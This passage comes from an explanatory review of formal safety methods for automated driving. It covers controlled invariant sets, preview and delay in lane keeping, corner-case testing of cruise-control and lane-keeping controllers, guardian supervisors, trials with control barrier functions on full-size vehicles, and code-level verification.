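With fewer than eight steps of preview, the lane-keeping problem has no controlled invariant set, so from any starting state, some permitted road would force the car out of its limits. A steering command takes ten steps of 0.1 s, or one second, to have any effect. The road may turn at up to 0.05 rad/s, which at 30 m/s is a curve with a radius of 600 m. Without preview, the road can therefore turn by 0.05 rad before the car responds, which is the entire permitted yaw-angle error. With eight steps of preview, only the last 0.2 s is unknown, and the unforeseen turn is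 at most 0.01 rad. At that speed, eight steps cover 24 m of road, which a camera can easily see. A one-second delay is severe, though, and a car with quicker steering would need less preview.

Liu and colleagues also simulated the effect of ignoring the delay. The delayed car broke its safety limits after 4.9 s under a supervisor computed for a car without delay, but stayed within them throughout the simulation under the supervisor that accounted for delay and preview.

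These studies allow steering angles of up to 90° in either direction, which looks odd, but in practice the limit on the yaw rate keeps the angle much smaller. With the car data from Xu and colleagues, any steering angle above about 4° would push the yaw rate past 0.3 rad/s within one step.

### How much preview is enough?

Preview can help even when there is no delay. In a simulation in *On the Value of Preview Information For Safety Control* (Liu and Ozay, 2021), a car supervised without preview left the lane at the second step, while a car with five steps of preview stayed in the lane from the same starting state on the same road. Liu and Ozay chose a state that was safe with preview but outside the maximal set without it, so the simulation shows that preview can keep a car in its lane in some situations, but not how often those situations occur.

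They also found that no amount of preview can keep a state safe if it could not stay safe even with the controller choosing both the steering and the disturbance. In one of their examples, the next state is u + d, where the input u can be at most 1 in size, the disturbance d can reach 5, and the state must stay between −1 and 1. Even a controller that knows the whole future fails here, because its input is too small to offset the largest disturbances.

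Liu and Ozay (2023), in *Quantifying the Value of Preview Information for Safety Control*, define "safety regret" as how far a given preview falls short of this limit. They prove that, under mild conditions, the regret shrinks exponentially for linear systems as the preview gets longer. For lane keeping without delay, they compute that the regret reaches zero with seven steps of preview, which would be 21 m of road at 30 m/s and 0.1 s per step. The measure counts a state as safe if the controller can handle at least one possible stretch of road ahead, so more preview might still help on a particular road. The result was computed from the model, not from a driving simulation, and it assumes exact preview. A real camera will always misjudge the curve a little, but Liu and Ozay leave noisy preview to future work.

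Another group (Pati, Hwang and Yong, 2024) has since combined preview with barrier functions in *Control Barrier Functions for Linear Continuous-Time Input-Delay Systems*. They calculate how far the car will drift before full steering stops its sideways motion, using the known curvature as far as the preview reaches and the worst case beyond it. An ordinary barrier function uses the worst case from the start, so it interferes more often. Their method requires the preview to be longer than the delay, whereas the 2020 method by Liu, Yang and Ozay covers preview up to the length of the delay.

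### Faster sets, and control outside them

In *Automaton-based Implicit Controlled Invariant Set Computation for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (2021), Liu, Anevlavis and colleagues report that computing the maximal set took 13 to 22 s, even with only four states. Their alternative took 0.03 to 0.07 s, so an engineer could recompute such a set almost instantly after changing the model or the limits.

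The method uses a controller that stores the last four values of the disturbance and assigns a steering command to each possible history. Because the model is linear, only the two extreme curvatures need to be considered. A preliminary feedback law also makes the effect of the starting state vanish after a few steps. Together, these two facts leave finitely many future situations, so safety becomes a finite list of linear inequalities in the current state and the unknown commands. A state belongs to the controlled invariant set if some choice of commands satisfies all the inequalities.

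This description of the set is implicit. Computing the set explicitly would require eliminating the unknown commands, which is slow. A supervisor can skip that step by solving for the commands and the steering angle together in its quadratic program.

When the controller could measure the current curvature, the implicit set covered at least 98.9% of the maximal set on gentle curves, with road yaw rates up to 0.05 rad/s. At 0.07 rad/s, which corresponds to a curve of about 430 m radius, coverage fell to about 75%, and without the measurement the method found no set. The number of inequalities also grows exponentially with the number of states. A test system with ten states had about 360,000 inequalities, which took 339 s to compute, but the usual method failed to finish within an hour even for six states.

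These methods rely on linear models. *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems* instead models the car as a small neural network, with hidden layers of eight and four units, trained to imitate a simpler steering model with two states. The car drives at only 6 m/s, so the example is much easier than highway lane keeping, but it shows a way to compute invariant sets for models learned from data.

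None of the supervisors described so far defines what to do once the car is outside the maximal set, for instance after a sudden cut-in. *Opportunistic Safety Outside the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set* (2023), by Liu, Chen and Ozay with Gao of the University of Oxford, addresses this case. Outside the set, the worst permitted disturbance can force a safety violation, but the actual disturbance may be milder. The method finds the worst disturbance that the controller can still handle from the current state and chooses an input that is safe against it. It computes both together by solving an invariance problem for an auxiliary system.

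In the earlier ACC braking example, a gap of 55 m puts the car outside the set because the lead car may brake at up to 0.97 m/s². By the same formula, 55 m is enough if the lead car brakes at no more than about 0.52 m/s². An opportunistic controller would brake fully and keep the one-second headway in all those cases, even though it cannot guarantee that headway if the lead car brakes harder.

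## How has the approach been tested, on which vehicles and with which companies?

The proofs for ACC and lane keeping hold for simplified models of a car, so tests are needed to show whether a more realistic car behaves the same way. Nilsson and colleagues ran both of their 2016 controllers in CarSim, on a car model with 16 degrees of freedom and more than 30 continuous states, compared with three states in the design model.

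In the test scenario, the ACC car starts behind a slower car, which leaves the lane after 3 s. The ACC car then speeds up to its desired 25 m/s. At 13 s, another car cuts in 30 m ahead and starts to brake. Both controllers stayed within the limits on wheel force and headway throughout. The CarSim car closely followed the motion of the simple model.

This cut-in was manageable. By the formula from the earlier braking example, if the new lead car brakes at 0.97 m/s², the most the design allows for, it must be travelling at about 17.6 m/s or faster when it cuts in, rather than the 10 m/s in that example. The trial therefore tested the model in only one scenario, and one where the guarantee applies.

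The team also put the controllers on a radio-controlled model car, the only hardware test in the central paper. A small computer connected to the car ran them at 100 Hz, 50 times the rate that the design's half-second time step requires. This showed that the software is fast enough for real-time use. Nilsson and colleagues did not publish measured gaps or speeds from these runs, so the runs give little evidence of how well the controllers keep their distance.

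### Testing other people's controllers

A controlled invariant set can also help test controllers that somebody else designed. No ACC can handle every cut-in, so a crash in simulation may not indicate a fault in the software. In *Using control synthesis to generate corner cases*, Glen Chou, Ozay and four co-authors start every run inside a controlled invariant set, so any failure is due to the controller under test.

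The team took some starting points from the edge of the set, where few safe commands remain, and others from its interior. The lead car could hold its speed, brake as hard as permitted, accelerate to 20 m/s or follow a strategy from a "dual game". In this game, the software swaps the players and computes the states from which the lead car can force a violation whatever the ACC car does. No run starts in such a state, but a poor controller may enter one, and the lead car's strategy then guarantees a violation.

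The ACC requirement in these tests included a headway of at least 1.7 s and a gap of at least 4 m. The team tried three types of controller:

- Proportional controllers push or brake in proportion to the current speed error.
- Proportional-integral controllers also respond to the error that has built up over time.
- Predictive controllers use a model of the car to plan a short time ahead.

The table gives the share of runs in which each controller broke the requirement (the falsification rate) when the lead car braked as hard as permitted. Ranges cover interior and edge starting points and, in the proportional-integral row, three settings.

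| Controller | Broke the requirement | Headway below 1.7 s | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional, gain 600 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Proportional, gain 1,800 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Proportional, gain 4,000 | 100% | 20–25% | 13–15% |
| Proportional-integral | 100% | 42–95% | 29–72% |
| Predictive, 0.2 s ahead | 100% | 32–39% | 17–22% |
| Predictive, 0.8 s ahead | 23–25% | 23–25% | 13–15% |
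| Predictive, 2 s ahead | 25–29% | 25–28% | 13–14% |

The proportional controllers' target speed, the gap h divided by the desired headway ω_des, helps explain their 100% failure rate. Behind a stopped car, this target stays above zero until the gap is zero, so the controlled car creeps forward and always breaks the 4 m rule.

The gain k decides whether it also crashes. If the controller cancels the drag and stays within its force limits, the gap behind a stopped car obeys

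m · d²h/dt² + k · dh/dt + (k/ω_des) · h = 0,

which is the equation of a damped spring. When k is below 4m/ω_des, the gap swings through zero and the car hits the one in front. For the 1,462 kg car in the tests and any desired headway between 1.5 and 3.2 s, this threshold lies between 1,800 and 4,000. That fits the drop in the crash rate from 100% to about 14% between those two gains.

More worryingly, the two longer-range predictive controllers still crashed in about one run in seven, although a safe response existed every time. A likely reason is that they look at most 2 s ahead, while a car at 25 m/s needs about 8.5 s to stop with the braking available to ACC.

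Starting well inside the set often did not help when the lead car braked. With a large gap ahead, the controller first accelerates toward the desired speed and then approaches the slowed car too fast. Starting at the edge of the set was better for exposing mistakes in the first moments of a run, such as when the lead car was accelerating away.

In the lane-keeping tests, at 20 m/s, the predictive controllers met every limit on straight roads. On roads chosen to be difficult, the car left the lane in every run with the controller that planned two steps ahead, and in about 1% of runs with the one that planned 20 steps ahead. The 20-step controller still broke a limit on lateral velocity, yaw angle or yaw rate in up to 44% of runs. Those limits mainly protect comfort and keep the car within the range where the model is valid.

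### Comma AI's driving software

The team ran the same tests on real driving software, an open-source package from the start-up Comma AI. They connected its gas, brake and steering outputs to their simple car model and gave the software exact data on the next 50 m of road. They also changed one equation in the software's model of the vehicle because this made the software work better with their interface.

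As an ACC, the software never caused a crash, but it broke the requirement in 15% to 56% of runs, depending on the starting point and the lead car's behavior. When the lead car braked fully, the rate was 29% for runs that started in the interior and 48% for runs that started at the edge. The software often came closer than 4 m, although 4 m is a desired minimum in its own code.

In lane keeping, the modified software left the lane in at most 3.8% of runs but broke at least one limit in at least 87%. The original version rarely left the lane on straight roads but left it in every run on the harshest roads. In example runs with a supervisor, the same software stayed in its lane.

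These numbers can't be used to rank products. The team did not tune its own controllers properly, and warned that the simple car model and the interface might misrepresent how Comma AI's software drives a real car. The team had also not yet tested newer versions of the software, in which Comma AI had replaced the lane-keeping controller with a predictive one.

The team also ran S-TaLiRo, a general tool that looks for violations by random search. It found an ACC violation by Comma AI's software in 68% of its searches, but only 51% of the searches found one that started inside the invariant set. The other 17% found only violations that started outside the set, which may have been unavoidable.

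S-TaLiRo can handle more complicated requirements than the invariant-set method, which covers only safety. It also needs no equations for the car, whereas the invariant-set method requires a model simple enough to compute the set. On 111 starting points from which the lead car could force a violation, S-TaLiRo took 43 s to find one for each, and the dual game took 170 s. The team suggests combining the two methods by giving tools like S-TaLiRo starting points from the invariant set.

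### Toyota, Ford and MathWorks

Toyota Research Institute helped fund the corner-case study. Ozay has also worked with Toyota on software that monitors a human driver and takes over only when the driver attempts something unsafe. The Automotive Research Center gives the example of a driver who starts to change lanes while another car is in the blind spot.

In *Intention-Aware Supervisory Control with Driving Safety Applications* (2019), Sahin, Liu and colleagues, including Ozay, describe a system of this kind, which they call a guardian. Toyota Research Institute funded part of the work. The guardian supervises a car overtaking another on a two-lane road. It must keep the two cars at least 10 m apart lengthwise until the overtaking car has moved into the left lane.

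A supervisor designed for everything the other driver might do would interfere often. The guardian starts with such a supervisor, whose invariant set allows for a lead car that changes speed instantly. While this supervisor is running, the guardian compares the lead car's motion with two models of its driver. The aggressive driver matches the overtaking car's speed, which makes passing harder, and the cautious one makes passing easier. When the observed motion is impossible under one model, the guardian switches to the invariant set for the other. This set contains the initial set, so the overtaking car is still in a safe state after the switch, and its driver has more freedom.

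The proof holds only if the lead driver fits one of the two models and does not switch to the other while the cars are within 60 m of each other. Real drivers vary more than that, and the team planned to learn more models from driving data.

In a MATLAB simulation, a program imitating a bad driver crashed into the lead car when the guardian was off but not when it was on. The guardian rarely overrode a careful driver. Sahin and colleagues also recorded a person overtaking in a driving simulator with a real steering wheel, and worked out afterwards when the guardian would have intervened. They found that knowing the lead driver's type greatly reduced the need for overrides. They did not test the guardian in a real car.

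A poster for Ozay's National Science Foundation project lists Toyota Research Institute, Ford and MathWorks, the maker of MATLAB, as "industry interactions". It gives no details, but *Fuel Cell Thermal Management*, a joint paper by Yang, Karnik and colleagues, describes one project with Ford. The team synthesized a controller that brings a fuel cell to between 340 and 350 K (about 67 to 77 °C) and keeps it there. Ford funded the research, and two of the five authors worked there. The team wrote the requirement in linear temporal logic and computed the controller from a finite abstraction, as PESSOA does for ACC, but tested it only in simulation. The paper is evidence of Ford's interest in the method, but not in its use for ACC or lane keeping.

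The paper by Xu and colleagues on running lane keeping and ACC together won a Best New Application Paper Award from the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society. Toyota Research Institute's *U‑M and TRI Researchers Develop Control Software* describes the research as a joint project with the University of Michigan. Ozay is not an author of the paper, but the University of Michigan lists the award among the news on her page.

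### Full-size vehicles

Other groups have tested related controllers, based on control barrier functions, on full-size vehicles.

Gunter, Nice and colleagues, in *Experimental testing of a control barrier function on an automated vehicle* (2022), report on a Toyota RAV4 that they drove in normal traffic in Nashville, mostly on freeways. They deliberately gave it an unsafe cruise controller that holds a set speed and ignores the cars ahead. A barrier function was supposed to maintain a headway of 2 s by limiting the commanded acceleration u to

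u ≤ (v_L − v)/2 + 0.05 · (h − 2v),

with v, v_L and h as in the 2016 model. A trained driver was ready to take over.

In 1.9 hours of driving under this system, the car followed another vehicle 106 times. In 55 of these cases, the headway was below 2 s at the start, usually because another car had cut in. The system restored the 2 s headway every time, but slowly. When the formula sets the acceleration, the missing distance halves about every 7 s.

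The headway also fell below 2 s without a cut-in, to 1.17 s at worst, and the largest shortfall in distance was 8.7 m. This could not happen if the model were perfect. Gunter and colleagues suspect that the causes were errors and delays in the sensors and actuators, as well as slopes in the road. The two control programs alone could add as much as 0.1 s of delay.

The brakes may also have contributed, because the design includes no limit on how hard the car can brake. If a car merges with exactly 2 s of headway but drives 10 m/s slower, the formula requires immediate braking at 5 m/s². The 2016 ACC controllers can brake at only about 2.9 m/s², and their invariant sets account for that limit. The same sensor errors and delays would still affect them, so problems like those in the RAV4 tests could occur with them too.

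Vörös, Li and colleagues from Michigan and Toyota Research Institute tested a lane-keeping system with a safety filter on a custom-built electric vehicle on a closed track (*Lane-Keeping Guardian with Safety Filter*, 2025). Ozay was not an author. A driver tried to steer out of a 3.5 m wide virtual lane, which he could not see, at speeds of 6, 8 and 10 m/s (22 to 36 km/h). The filter changed his steering only when necessary.

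The vehicle stayed in the lane at all three speeds, and its lateral acceleration remained below 2 m/s². The filter accounts for all four corners of the vehicle, whereas the lane-keeping limits in Ozay's papers apply to the car's center. However, the filter uses a very simple steering model that ignores the sideways slip of the tires.

The vehicle left the computed safe region slightly in places but stayed in the lane, because the region is an ellipse that fits inside the true safe set with a margin. When the 1.8 m wide vehicle points straight along the lane, its center can be 0.85 m from the middle before a side crosses the line, but the ellipse allows only 0.60 m. The 25 cm margin was enough to cover the model's errors at these speeds. Vörös and colleagues say that higher speeds will require a model that includes the tires and the flexibility of the steering system.

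A follow-up article, *Safe Lane-Keeping With Control Barrier Functions* by Vörös, Jiang and colleagues (2026), puts the filter on top of an automatic lane-keeping controller. The filter again kept a test vehicle inside its lane.

### Checking the code

Even when the model is accurate, the proof covers the mathematical control law and not the program that runs on the car. Small changes to that program can have large effects. In the Comma AI tests, changing one equation reduced the rate of lane departures on the harshest roads from 100% to less than 4%.

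In *Compositional code-level safety verification for automated driving controllers*, Nenchev, Imrie and colleagues (2025) argue that formal methods for automated driving have mostly dealt with the vehicle's overall behavior and not with the code it runs. They also argue that the code checks strongly advised by the automotive safety standard ISO 26262 do not capture how the vehicle behaves. Nenchev was at BMW when he did this research.

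Their method first splits the safety requirement into separate contracts for ACC and lane keeping and computes a controlled invariant set for each. A bounded model checker, which examines every possible run of a program up to a fixed number of steps, then checks whether the controller's actual code, starting from any state in the set, issues a command that keeps the car in the set one step later.

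Checking one step is enough, because if the code can never take the car out of the invariant set in a single step, it can never take it out at all. Earlier code checks that didn't use an invariant set had to cover many steps of the program, and their computing time generally grew exponentially with the number of steps. For a controller that contains a neural network, Nenchev and colleagues check the network with a specialized tool and the surrounding code with the model checker.

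They applied the method to seven types of ACC and lane-keeping controller, and each check took minutes on an ordinary workstation. The method covers every state in the set, while tests from sampled starting points can miss a bug. Because it relies on a model of the car, they recommend using it alongside road data and conventional tests, which can reveal behavior the model leaves out.

The invariant set takes the most computation. An engineer who has synthesized a controller with the polyhedral method already has this set, and could use it to check that the program in the car does what the proof assumes.
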